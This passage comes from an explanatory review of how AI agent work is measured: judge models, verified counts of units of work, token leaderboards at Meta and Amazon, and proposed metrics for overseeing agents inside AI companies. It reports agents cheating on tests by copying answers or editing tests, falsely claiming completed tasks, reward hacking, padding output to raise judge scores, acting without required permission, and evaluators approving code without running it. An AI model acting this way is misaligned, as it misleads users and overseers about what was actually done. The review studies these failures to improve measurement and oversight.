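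However, they tested only one judge model, so they can't say how much a better one would help. A judge given the results of many earlier page experiments might predict visitors' reactions fairly well, even without this page's conversion data.

### From 33 conversions to 104 and back to 91

The first run with the self-report gate shows how a loop can lose what it has gained:

| Cycle | Change | Effect | Conversions |
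|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 33 |
| 1 | Removed two early sign-up steps | +14 | 47 |
| 2 | Rewrote the landing page with a clear headline and call to action | +48 | 95 |
| 3 | Removed a verification step | +9 | 104 |
| 4 | Added social proof above the call to action | −6 | 98 |
| 5 | Put an email field on the landing page | −1 | 97 |
| 6 | Added a testimonial with a name | −6 | 91 |

The loop recorded six improvements, but only the first three were real. The original page had obvious faults, and fixing them helped. The agent then made changes that are commonly recommended for sign-up pages but didn't work on this one. It still finished far above its starting point, but it would have done better to stop after the third cycle. The other two runs with this gate lost even more, falling on average from a peak of about 90 conversions to about 70.

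The third change also shows a problem with the measured gate. Removing verification makes sign-up easier, but some of the extra accounts may be fake or have mistyped addresses. In another run, the judge rejected a similar change for this reason. The simulator recorded a gain of 7, so the rejection counts as one of the judge's errors, although a real company might well agree with the judge. Conversions are a proxy, and a gate that measures only conversions will keep any change that raises them.

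The measured gate also didn't reduce wasted work. Ten of the agent's 18 changes under that gate brought no improvement, the same number as under each of the other two. The gate protected the result by undoing those changes, but the agent still spent most of its cycles on them.

The measured gate normally gave the agent the new number of conversions and how much it had changed. To test whether this information mattered, Park and Choi ran a version that showed the agent only whether the gate had kept its change. Final conversions averaged 110.0 without the numbers and 113.0 with them. With three runs of each version, this difference means little, and most of the benefit apparently came from undoing bad changes.

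### When the files show success

Park and Choi's explanation implies that the judge should do well if it can see success in the files. They tested this with a second task, in which the page had to meet five requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three sign-up steps, and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge made no errors, accepting every change that met another requirement and rejecting all the others.

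The agent behaved much as before, polishing the wording and adding placeholder text after it had met all five requirements. The judge rejected these edits because they met no further requirement. The self-report gate accepted them, and half of the changes it kept achieved nothing.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the judge saw only part of the files, and 17% of the changes it accepted on this task brought no improvement. These errors disappeared when Park and Choi gave it the full text, the exact changes and its past verdicts.

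Commercial tools already use judges of this kind. Claude Code's `/goal` command lets a user set a condition and have the agent work until it holds. After each turn, a small model reads the conversation and decides whether the agent has met the condition. It can't run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate, such as passing tests. This fits Park and Choi's results. A condition such as "sign-ups have risen" would be riskier, because the judge would depend on the figures the agent looked up and reported.

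Claude Code also stops the loop if the agent answers the judge for several turns without making a tool call, which Anthropic describes as a lack of progress. This catches an agent that only talks, but it would miss one that reread the same file every turn. Users can guard against this by adding a turn limit to the condition or by checking the result with a script instead of the model.

### Limits of the pilot

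Park and Choi call their experiment a pilot. It used one agent model, one main task and three runs per gate. They wrote down their hypotheses beforehand but didn't complete the procedure for locking them in, and they changed one definition. The original plan counted an accepted change as an error only if conversions stayed exactly the same. By that definition, all three gates had an error rate of zero on the main task, because every unhelpful change they accepted lowered conversions. The new definition makes more sense, and Park and Choi report the results under both.

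The simulated visitors are a larger problem, because Park and Choi chose the formula that determines how the visitors behave. If social proof had attracted visitors, as it may on some real sites, more of the agent's changes would have worked and the judge would have made fewer errors. Park and Choi therefore claim only that there is a gap between the judge and the measured gate, not that the gap is a particular size.

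Real sign-ups also vary by chance. If about 100 people sign up in each cycle, the difference between two cycles has a standard deviation of about 14, much larger than the losses of 6, 1 and 6 in the run above. A gate that keeps any change followed by a rise would keep a change that loses six sign-ups about a third of the time. More visitors or a longer wait would reduce these errors, and a faster loop would increase them. Such a gate also rejects useful maintenance that leaves sign-ups unchanged, and changes that help only after a later change is made.

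### Judges that look for cheating in code

Other research on judges has had mixed results. Judges did well in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark that Park and Choi discuss. The benchmark gave coding agents 154 difficult programming-contest problems. The agents worked in a folder that contained most of the tests, so they could cheat by copying the expected answers into their code or by editing the tests. A judge then read the problem and the agent's final code and decided whether the solution was honest.

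On problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 missed no known case of cheating and raised one false alarm. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, made no errors. Hidden tests added little to the judges' verdicts, and some solutions that relied on shortcuts passed these tests too.

The 308 submissions used to compare the judges included only 12 confirmed cases of cheating. People mainly reviewed submissions that a judge or another automatic check had flagged, so they may have missed some cheating. Gabor and colleagues expect cheating to be harder to detect in larger codebases, and cite another study in which judges did much worse on SWE-bench problems than on contest problems.

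These results are compatible with Park and Choi's, because anyone who reads the code can see an answer copied into it. GPT-5's two misses also fit, since both involved a problem with an incorrect test that the judge couldn't see. Without the test, code written to pass it may look like an honest mistake.

But a judge of this kind can't detect empty activity, because an agent that reads a file sixteen times before solving the problem submits the same code as one that reads it once.

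### False claims of completion

A judge that reads the full record has more evidence, but it may not use it well. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied failed runs in which the agent claimed success. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database shows no such change. Of 1,730 failed runs on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, 616 ended with a false claim of success.

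Advani tested five judge models on a sample of runs, using five different sets of instructions. The best combination of model and instructions had an AUROC of 0.64 for telling false successes from real ones, and most were close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Giving the judges the exact requirements of the task didn't raise the best result.

The effect of confident language on the judges explains part of the problem. Three of the judges rated runs with phrases such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted failure. But when Advani removed the final message, the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge, rose only from 0.576 to 0.640, so misleading final messages can't be the whole explanation.

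Unlike Park and Choi's judge, these judges probably had useful evidence available, since a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs in the final messages reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. If a person could check only a tenth of all runs, the runs picked by the classifier would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But the classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. Rewriting an admission of failure in a confident style also changed its verdict in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases, so training an agent against it would probably teach the agent to change its wording.

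Advani also examined AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for payments, shopping and music. In the typical false success there, the agent read a lot and changed nothing. For example, it would request payment records several times and then report that it had finished the task. Such a run resembles log C, the run of sixteen reads, but ends with a false claim.

According to Advani, judges of these runs treated a long series of calls as evidence of success, even if none of them changed anything. If so, an agent could mislead a judge just by making many calls. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the test set contained no real successes, only 100 false successes and 100 runs in which the agent admitted failure. A perfect judge would mark all 200 runs as incomplete and might rate both groups the same, which would give an AUROC of about 0.5. The best judge's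 AUROC of 0.54 therefore doesn't show that it was bad at recognising failure. A better test would be to add useless reads to a run and check whether the judge's verdict changes.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, found that a judge can make good use of the record under simpler conditions. He inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs whose faults left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the correct runs just as often because its input for them was identical. When he told the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of this kind and flagged none of 100 correct runs. Advani's judges didn't benefit from similar instructions, perhaps because a single inserted fault is easier to find than the cause of a real failure.

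### Access to the result

In a loop, a judge's errors also affect later work, because the agent acts on the judge's feedback. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had models revise answers that had to meet constraints stated in the instructions. The first answers met 84% of the constraints. Answers revised after feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the task met only 70%, and the loss grew with each round. Simply telling the models to revise their answers raised the share to 87%, and a correct list of the failed constraints raised it to 90%.

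Few real loops would hide the whole task from the judge, but feedback did almost as much damage when the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints. This can easily happen if a company keeps its rules in a separate prompt. A more expensive judge didn't make up for missing information either. In another test, the most capable judge without the source documents found errors less reliably than a mid-range judge with them.

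One remedy is to let the judge inspect the result itself. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a program records which files' contents reached the agent, and a judge compares this record with what the agent claims to have read. The comparison can expose a false claim of activity, but it can't show whether the reading was useful.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went further by giving judges tools to search the web, query databases and operate office programs, and tested them on 155 tasks. The office-program tasks deliberately included long successful runs and short failed ones, so that a judge couldn't go by length alone. Access to tools raised the average F1 score by 0.13, but only to 0.72. A judge with tools still has to decide what to inspect and what the findings mean. Park and Choi's measured gate was more reliable in their experiment because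 it only compared two numbers.

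## Counting verified units of work

A gate that compares two numbers needs a number that tracks progress on the work, as sign-ups did in Park and Choi's loop. Many jobs come with such a number, such as 50 records to correct or 100 files to find. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on these jobs by how many distinct items an external check has accepted.

### The definition of verified progress

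Suppose the job asks for N items. Let D(t) be the set of distinct items that the agent has submitted by step t, and let V(x) be 1 if the check accepts item x and 0 if it doesn't. Verified progress is

valid count(t) = number of items x in D(t) with V(x) = 1

The run is complete once this count reaches N. For example, an agent that has to find ten items might make these twelve submissions:

| Item | Times submitted | Accepted | Added to the count |
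|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | yes | 1 |
| B | 2 | yes | 1 |
| C, D and E | 1 each | yes | 3 |
| F | 2 | no | 0 |
| G | 1 | no | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 5 of 7 items | 5 |

Submitting A three more times adds nothing to the count, because a set contains each item only once, and resubmitting F adds nothing because the check rejects it again. If the agent repaired F so that it passed, the count would rise by one, so a useful retry still earns credit. The sixteen reads in log C would score zero.

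Progress inflation occurs when the agent reports more than the check has accepted. An agent that reported all twelve submissions would overstate its progress by seven, which is an error of 0.7 when divided by the target of ten. Cai and colleagues call it a false completion when the agent claims to be finished before the count reaches N, and premature stopping when it gives up or turns to the user before then.

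They record repeated work separately because it uses up the agent's budget without lowering the count. Repeated work includes duplicate submissions, further attempts at a unit that has already passed, and failed retries.

### Finding up to 100 items

In the first experiment, agents searched three open-source Python projects for items that matched a description, such as test or documentation files. There were 36 tasks, nine each for targets of 10, 25, 50 and 100 items, with budgets of 30 to 180 steps. Cai and colleagues ran three OpenAI models in two simple agent frameworks, and varied the controller, the program that carries out the model's actions:

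- The standard controller carries out each action as the model requests it.
- The gated controller also refuses to end the run before the count reaches the target.
- StateQGP adds a record of submitted items and viewed search pages. It removes duplicates and turns a repeated search into a request for the next unseen page.

These are the results for one of the frameworks, LangGraph:

| Model | Standard: completed | Standard: duplicates | Gated: completed | Gated: duplicates | StateQGP: completed | StateQGP: duplicates |
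|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 8.3% | 86.8% | 2.8% | 88.1% | 72.2% | 0% |
| gpt-4.1 | 30.6% | 68.1% | 38.9% | 74.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| gpt-5.4 | 16.7% | 66.3% | 22.2% | 74.3% | 77.8% | 0% |

Another table in the paper gives higher duplicate rates for the same runs, up to 91.8%, apparently because it pools all submissions while the first averages over runs. In both tables, most submissions with the standard controller were duplicates. The rate also depends on the framework, since only 11.2% of gpt-5.4's submissions were duplicates in the other framework.

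The weakest and strongest models failed in different ways. With the standard controller in LangGraph, gpt-4.1-mini never stopped early, but it used up its budget in 91.7% of runs. gpt-5.4 stopped before reaching the target in 58.3% of runs. gpt-4.1-mini found fewer than half as many valid items as gpt-5.4, but a manager who counted steps would probably have preferred it.

The gate prevented early stopping but improved task completion only slightly. The share of completed tasks rose in five of the six combinations of model and framework, mostly by a few points, and the share of duplicates also rose in five of six. An agent that isn't allowed to stop and has lost track of what it has done tends to spend the remaining steps repeating work.

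StateQGP worked much better, but removing duplicates was not the main reason. In a test with gpt-4.1, removing duplicates alone brought no more success than the gate. Remembering search pages raised the share of completed tasks to 44.4%, with or without duplicate removal. Adding a buffer that lets the controller submit documents the agent has already seen raised it to 72.2%. The controller was therefore doing part of the job, which may be why gpt-4.1-mini did as well with it as gpt-4.1.

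A strong model with a memory system could do without this help. Two general memory systems each brought gpt-5.4 to 72.2%, with duplicates below 1%, but neither brought gpt-4.1-mini above 5.6%.

Commercial agents also had trouble with the largest target. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with gpt-5.4 each completed seven of nine tasks when the target was 50 items, but only three of nine when it was 100. Telling them to keep a checklist of accepted items, rejected items and the number remaining changed neither result. Cai and colleagues interpret this as a failure of persistence. But both agents completed exactly three tasks with either prompt, so some of the others may be hard for another reason, such as the search rarely returning the last valid items.

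### Small jobs from a backlog

The second experiment used 24 backlogs of small jobs, such as checking a field in a data file or correcting a file's metadata. A job counted only after a program had checked it, and the targets ranged from 3 to 20 jobs. Agents using the standard and gated controllers completed none of the backlogs in 288 runs. Agents using UnitQGP, a controller that tracks unfinished jobs and steers the agent back to them, completed 50.0% with gpt-4.1-mini, 29.2% with gpt-4.1 and 25.0% with gpt-5.4.

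The low baseline may have little to do with persistence. Without UnitQGP or a memory system, gpt-5.4 didn't get a single job accepted, even though one job takes hardly any persistence. The same model completed 41.7% and 45.8% of the backlogs with the two memory systems, so it could do the work. Cai and colleagues saw agents inspect the same material repeatedly without submitting anything, which suggests that they didn't master the sequence of checking and submitting. Counting accepted jobs revealed this problem, which a count of inspections would have hidden.

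False completions were rare here, occurring in 8 of the 288 runs where the controller allowed them, all with the same memory system. Early stopping was much more common, occurring in 20.8% to 79.2% of runs with a memory system. Cai and colleagues define progress inflation but don't report how often it happened, so the experiments don't show how much agents overstate their counts.

Early stopping also occurs on longer and more varied tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1, and on one task seven models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. When Kimi K2.6 stopped early, its score averaged only 0.11.

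A gate can do more if it checks the evidence for each part of an answer. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) describes a gate that requires the agent to link each required value to the tool outputs that support it. A program then recalculates the value. If a check fails, the run continues and the agent gets a code for the reason. In 66 runs that began with incomplete evidence, this gate allowed no unsupported finishes, compared with 40 under an existing controller. It added about 0.9 turns and 4,650 tokens per run. The tasks were synthetic and allowed only three additional tool calls, which limited the repetition that Cai and colleagues saw. Somebody also has to list the required values, and the gate can't detect an omission from that list.

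### What the count leaves out

Verified counts suit work that divides into several units. A single bug fix can only count as zero or one, which makes the count an ordinary outcome measure. The units also need to be set in advance, as they were in these experiments, because an agent that chose its own could split one repair into ten units.

The count also treats easy and hard units alike. With UnitQGP, agents completed all 18 runs on backlogs that involved validating files, but none of the 12 on backlogs of consistency checks, where they averaged a third of a unit. Agents rewarded for the number of accepted units would do best by taking only the easy ones. Weighting units by difficulty would help, but somebody would have to estimate the difficulty beforehand.

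Wrong submissions use up steps but carry no other penalty. Cai and colleagues allow several items in one submission, so an agent could submit everything the search returns and rely on the check to pick out the valid items. The reward for recall in Dariani and colleagues' chemistry experiments also fails to penalize wrong items, though here the step budget limits how far an agent can exploit this. A user who receives 100 valid files mixed with 400 wrong ones might not consider the job finished.

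Finally, a full count can hide broken rules, as with the customer-service successes that Cao, Driouich and Thomas examined. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get care, for example by ordering a walker. A program checked each action against the rules. Of the 921 runs that achieved every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke at least one rule, most often by acting without a necessary permission. Claude Opus 5 achieved every outcome in 81.6% of its runs, but did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5%.

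### Four ways to check code

Cai and colleagues chose units that a program can check reliably, but most software work is harder to check. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified, so a count of passed tasks would have been about twice the number of patches that were ready to use. The patches came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, which, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

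*The Verification Horizon*, whose monitor for known shortcuts appeared earlier, compares four kinds of check for training coding agents: tests, rubrics, users and other agents. The Qwen Team judges each by whether it is practical to use at scale, captures what the user wants, and holds up when a model trains against it. The paper finds that none meets all three criteria.

Tests are easy to run, but they may not match the task. One task's description was just "do-while loop", but its tests also required an unrelated operator. Another task was about a package that failed to import, but its tests checked physics calculations. A third task's tests required a misspelled message, so correct code failed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that tests from open-source projects are often too strict because their authors wrote them for one specific change. A count of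 verified work can therefore miss valid work as well as include bad work.

Agents can also pass the tests for individual features without building a program that works as a whole. *SpecBench* (2026) measures this problem on 30 programming tasks. It compares the pass rate on tests of single features with the pass rate on a set of hidden tests, and treats the gap as a measure of reward hacking.

For web pages, the Qwen Team used rubrics that averaged 25.9 items per page. A judge that read the code and looked at screenshots ranked eight models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons between pages. When such judges supplied the training reward, models wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores. Output length stayed stable when a program clicked through each page in a browser and the judge graded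 what happened.

Users know best what they want, but they seldom say whether they got it. In 125,528 conversations between software engineers and a coding assistant, 76.6% of replies after the initial request contained no verdict on the assistant's work, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. A language model extracted these verdicts, so this check also depends on a judge. Users can also be wrong, as when one approved a function after reading only its first line.

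The fourth check, an evaluating agent, comes closest to a verified count. It splits a program's description into a checklist, tests each item and reports the share that pass. It also gives an overall score, because some items matter more than others. The team compared both numbers with the results of existing tests on 104 tasks and concluded that the overall score was consistently more accurate, but its own tables are less clear. With three of the five versions of the evaluator's instructions, the share of passed items correlated better with the tests. With the version the team adopted, the overall score did better for all four evaluator models, but only by 0.01 to 0.05, so giving every item the same weight apparently did little harm.

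The evaluator's behavior was a larger problem. It often approved code without running it, and sometimes repaired the code before grading it. It also did unnecessary work, reading large parts of a project when it needed only a few definitions. After the team wrote rules against these habits, the evaluator picked the best of up to four programs in 67.4% of cases, up from 57.9% with the first revised instructions. An even longer list of rules lowered this to 59.6%. Claude Opus 4.7, the best evaluator model, reached 70.4%.

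### Grading stagnation and repetition

Because checks on finished work miss wasted steps, *The Verification Horizon* includes a separate rubric for conduct, which an agent applies to the record of a run. One item covers repetition:

| Grade | Conduct when an approach fails |
|---|---|
| 4 | Changes approach quickly |
| 3 | Changes approach after one repetition |
| 2 | Repeats itself noticeably |
| 1 | Fails repeatedly with the same commands or approaches |
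| 0 | Makes random attempts without a diagnosis |

Other items cover needless tool calls, long waits and stopping to ask the user about things the agent could do itself. This rubric is less strict than Lean4AgenticRL's penalties for repeated commands, since a single repetition lowers the score by one grade. It also distinguishes a change of approach from random attempts, which a program that compares commands can't do. But another item gives full marks for checking and improving the work without being asked, so an agent that keeps re-running tests could lose points on one item and gain them on the other.

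The team used the rubric to compare two ways of training a model on the engineers' conversations. Ordinary imitation treated all the assistant's responses alike, while the other method made the model less likely to produce responses that users had rejected. On tasks that the models failed to solve, the second method raised the average efficiency grade by 34.5%, which the team attributes partly to fewer pointless retries. On solved tasks, no category improved by more than 6.8%. The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified also rose, from 54.2% to 59.8%. It is uncertain how much repetition fell, because a judge assigned the grades and the efficiency category combines repetition with several other faults.

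## Token leaderboards and other company measures of AI activity

Checklists and counts of accepted work take effort to set up, so some companies have judged their use of AI by the token counts already on their bills. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters of text and that a prompt of one or two sentences is about 30 tokens. In 2026, using as many tokens as possible to look productive became known as "tokenmaxxing".

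Agents use tokens quickly because the model processes the earlier context again at each step. Suppose an agent reads the same 2,000-token file sixteen times, and every copy stays in its context. The model processes one copy after the first read, two after the second and sixteen after the last. In total, it processes 136 copies, or 272,000 tokens, compared with 2,000 for a single read. Re-reading therefore raises the token count faster than the action count.

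### Two leaderboards built by employees

An employee of Meta built Claudeonomics, a leaderboard named after Anthropic's Claude models. It showed the company's top 250 token users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that the top user averaged 281 billion. That is about 108,000 tokens per second, day and night, so agents must have used most of them. Some employees kept agents running for hours to raise their totals.

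The leaderboard went offline in April 2026, two days after the news site The Information reported on it. According to the closing notice, it closed because people had shared its data outside the company. Meta said the employee took it down without a request from the company. Neither explanation involves waste, so the closure isn't evidence that Meta thought people were gaming the ranking.

The evidence of gaming is stronger at Amazon, where a group of employees built KiroRank. It ranked staff by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI development platform. Amazon also wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) describes staff using MeshClaw, another internal tool, to run agents on unnecessary tasks so that managers would see higher AI use.

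Amazon closed its KiroRank leaderboard on 29 May 2026. Some staff had assigned agents needless work to climb the ranking, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*, which retells a Financial Times report. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told employees that the leaderboard was well intentioned but had raised costs.

Amazon's official accounts put less weight on the gaming. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘We may be flying blind’* that the company described KiroRank as a beta that only some employees used. Amazon said it measures tokens to understand cost and efficiency, and discourages using them to judge developers' productivity. In its internal announcement, it said it closed the leaderboard because it had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Several employees told 404 Media that they suspected the real reasons were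 cheating and cost. Some admitted to cheating themselves, including one whose managers had complained that the employee used AI too little.

These reports are good evidence that gaming happened, but they rely largely on unnamed employees and don't show how common it was. Amazon could estimate this by comparing token use before and after the closure. If token use fell sharply while the amount of finished work stayed the same, much of the earlier use was probably waste.

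Stuck agents and badly designed training rewards can also produce empty activity, but here people asked for it, which makes it harder to detect from the agent's logs. An agent that accurately summarises fifty documents nobody needs will pass a conformance check and a verified count, because neither measures whether the task was worth doing.

### Amazon's replacement measure

Amazon reportedly now uses a measure called "normalised deployments", but public descriptions of it differ. According to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, it measures how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. The Miami Herald, which credits Business Insider, describes it as a measure of AI-assisted code that ships. Neither report gives a formula or explains what "normalised" means.

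How a developer could game the measure depends on what it counts. A developer could satisfy a count of regular AI users with one trivial AI-assisted change a week, or inflate a count of deployments by splitting one change into five. Either count would at least stop rewarding agents that produce no code.

Amazon hasn't given up on the older metrics either. In a memo to engineers that it published in October 2026, its leaders call token use, adoption rates and counts of code changes "deeply flawed". But *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the leaders also say the input metrics have correlated well with the outputs that matter. They think engineers can appropriately use the metrics, with care, when considering their careers and their organisation's performance. This seems to conflict with the company's earlier statement that it discourages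 judging productivity by tokens. It is unclear whether managers use the metrics in formal reviews or promotions.

The correlation is also weak support for using them this way. Teams that use more AI may well deliver more today, but engineers who think their careers depend on token use have a reason to raise it without delivering anything. The memo sensibly advises managers to check whether delivery has risen to match on the teams with the heaviest AI use. This could expose needless agent tasks, unless managers measure delivery by the number of code changes, which agents can also inflate.

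### Doubling pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which colleagues normally review before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests within twelve months.

The average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers in the same months, and estimated an increase of 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level.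 He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

A public target gives people a reason to inflate the number, so the researchers looked for signs of gaming:

- Pull requests hardly increased when the target was announced. The increase began when each developer started using AI.
- The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which is the opposite of what splitting would produce.
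- New features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, so the extra work wasn't mainly routine maintenance.
- Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

These checks make simple padding unlikely, but they leave other possibilities open. Gaming could begin when a developer adopts AI, because agents make padding easier. Agents may also write more lines for the same job. Some of the bug fixes may repair errors that agents introduced, in which case the error and its repair count as two pull requests even though the software is no better than before. He and colleagues acknowledge that their checks "do not show the value of the added code."

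The company's quality measures stayed fairly stable, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. However, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A merge in 2026 was therefore weaker evidence that a person had examined the code.

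The study also shows that a manager who used tokens to measure productivity would have greatly overestimated its growth. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code tokens rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7. Agents may have taken over more of the work on each change, so it doesn't follow that most of the tokens were wasted.

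### From code to releases

Merged code still has to be released before people can use it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows work beyond the merge, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. The study matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

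The table below gives their estimates for developers who adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. A commit is a saved set of related code changes.

| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
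| Releases | 1.3 times |

The effect is larger for measures closer to writing code. Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. If the company that He and colleagues studied followed a similar pattern, its releases would have risen much less than its pull requests, which doubled.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. People still have to review code and prepare releases, and more code can't easily replace that effort. In their model, each stage combines the output X of the previous stage with human effort H. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which is low. If both inputs have equal weight, an assumption made here to keep the example simple, the result is

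Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When X and H are both 1, Y is 1. Tripling X while H stays the same raises Y to only 1.24, and even unlimited code could raise it to only 1.26.

The gap between commits and releases doesn't measure empty activity, because useful code may be waiting for a reviewer and a single release may contain more improvements than before. The study also can't show how much of the extra code was needless, since it has only indirect evidence of quality and doesn't cover most software that companies build for their own use.

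The number of new apps rose overall across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or whether people need more time to find them. Either way, activity had grown much faster than use, although they report no leaderboard or target that would have encouraged gaming.

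### Agents' work inside AI companies

AI developers publish similar figures about their own agents. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 90% of its merged code, and OpenAI reports that its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) warns that such metrics may measure quantity rather than quality and that their relationship to research progress is uncertain. Some, such as the share of merged code, also have little room left to rise.

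Token counts are also a poor measure of progress. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's agents generated 130 billion tokens in producing its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Meta's top token user used more than twice as many in a month. The two counts may include different kinds of tokens, but nobody could tell from the totals which one came from work on a mathematical proof.

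Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, want to know how much control AI companies are handing over to agents. They propose that companies report seven measures to the US government or in public safety reports:

| What to measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Detection of problems | Share of deliberately planted flaws that both AI monitors and human reviewers miss |
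| Speed of response | Time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix |
| Autonomy in research | Level of automation for each type of task, from none to full, with a note of any line of research that AI leads throughout |
| Access to resources | Computing power, training runs and evaluation tools that agents can use without approval |
| Decisions reserved for people | List of major decisions that agents may not make |
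| Human judgement | Share of deliberately flawed agent proposals that people override |
| Breaches of those limits | Description of each case in which an agent made a reserved decision |

More activity wouldn't improve a company's results on the measures of oversight, and could make them worse. Anthropic's staff review about 50 agent transcripts a week, so at that pace an incident with 5,000 flags would take almost two years to review. But none of the seven measures shows whether agents' research is useful, so an agent could spend a week on pointless experiments without affecting any of them.

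They can also be gamed in other ways. A reviewer who rejected every proposal would get a perfect score for human judgement, so companies would also need to report how many sound proposals their reviewers reject. A company could make its planted flaws too obvious. Even honest tests probably overstate detection, as Pistillo and colleagues note, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

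He and colleagues couldn't tell from merge rates whether reviewers were still catching errors. An ordinary software company could find out by adding known bugs to a few pull requests, then removing any that reviewers missed before the software is released. US airport security already tests its staff this way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray screens.
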